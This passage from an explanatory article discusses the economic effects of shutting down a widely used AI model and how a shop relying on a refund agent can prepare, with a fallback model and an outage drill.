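Many businesses may depend on the same model, and an order to switch it off would stop every agent running on it, including those working properly. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a stop used too aggressively or without clear standards could cause disruption and economic harm. Smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to rely on a single model, according to Darren Guccione of Keeper Security.

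Both men sell security products, but their concern is reasonable, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June showed. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages, switching it off overnight could injure people who had nothing to do with the original danger.

This is a good argument against making a whole model the only thing anyone can stop, but a much weaker one against a button that halts one shop's refunds. If every company could reliably stop its own agents, governments would have fewer reasons to switch off everybody's. If governments could also suspend a single pattern of use, they could respond more narrowly when they did need to step in. Some emergencies would still require stopping the whole model, such as when the model itself has a dangerous ability that anyone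 could use.

The shop therefore has to prepare for someone else to press the stop. Guccione recommends listing the AI models a company uses and the processes that depend on them, and Barlet suggests having an alternative model ready. Switching to another model needs separate testing, because the new one may request actions in different combinations and expose faults that the old one never triggered.

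The shop could also test its preparations with a drill in which it cuts off the model for a day, without warning, and sees whether staff can still pay the refunds customers are owed. At its normal rate the agent pays 30 refunds a minute, or 14,400 in an eight-hour day. A clerk who needs two minutes for each refund could pay 240 a day, so doing all of the agent's work would take 60 clerks. The shop will have to decide beforehand which customers can wait.
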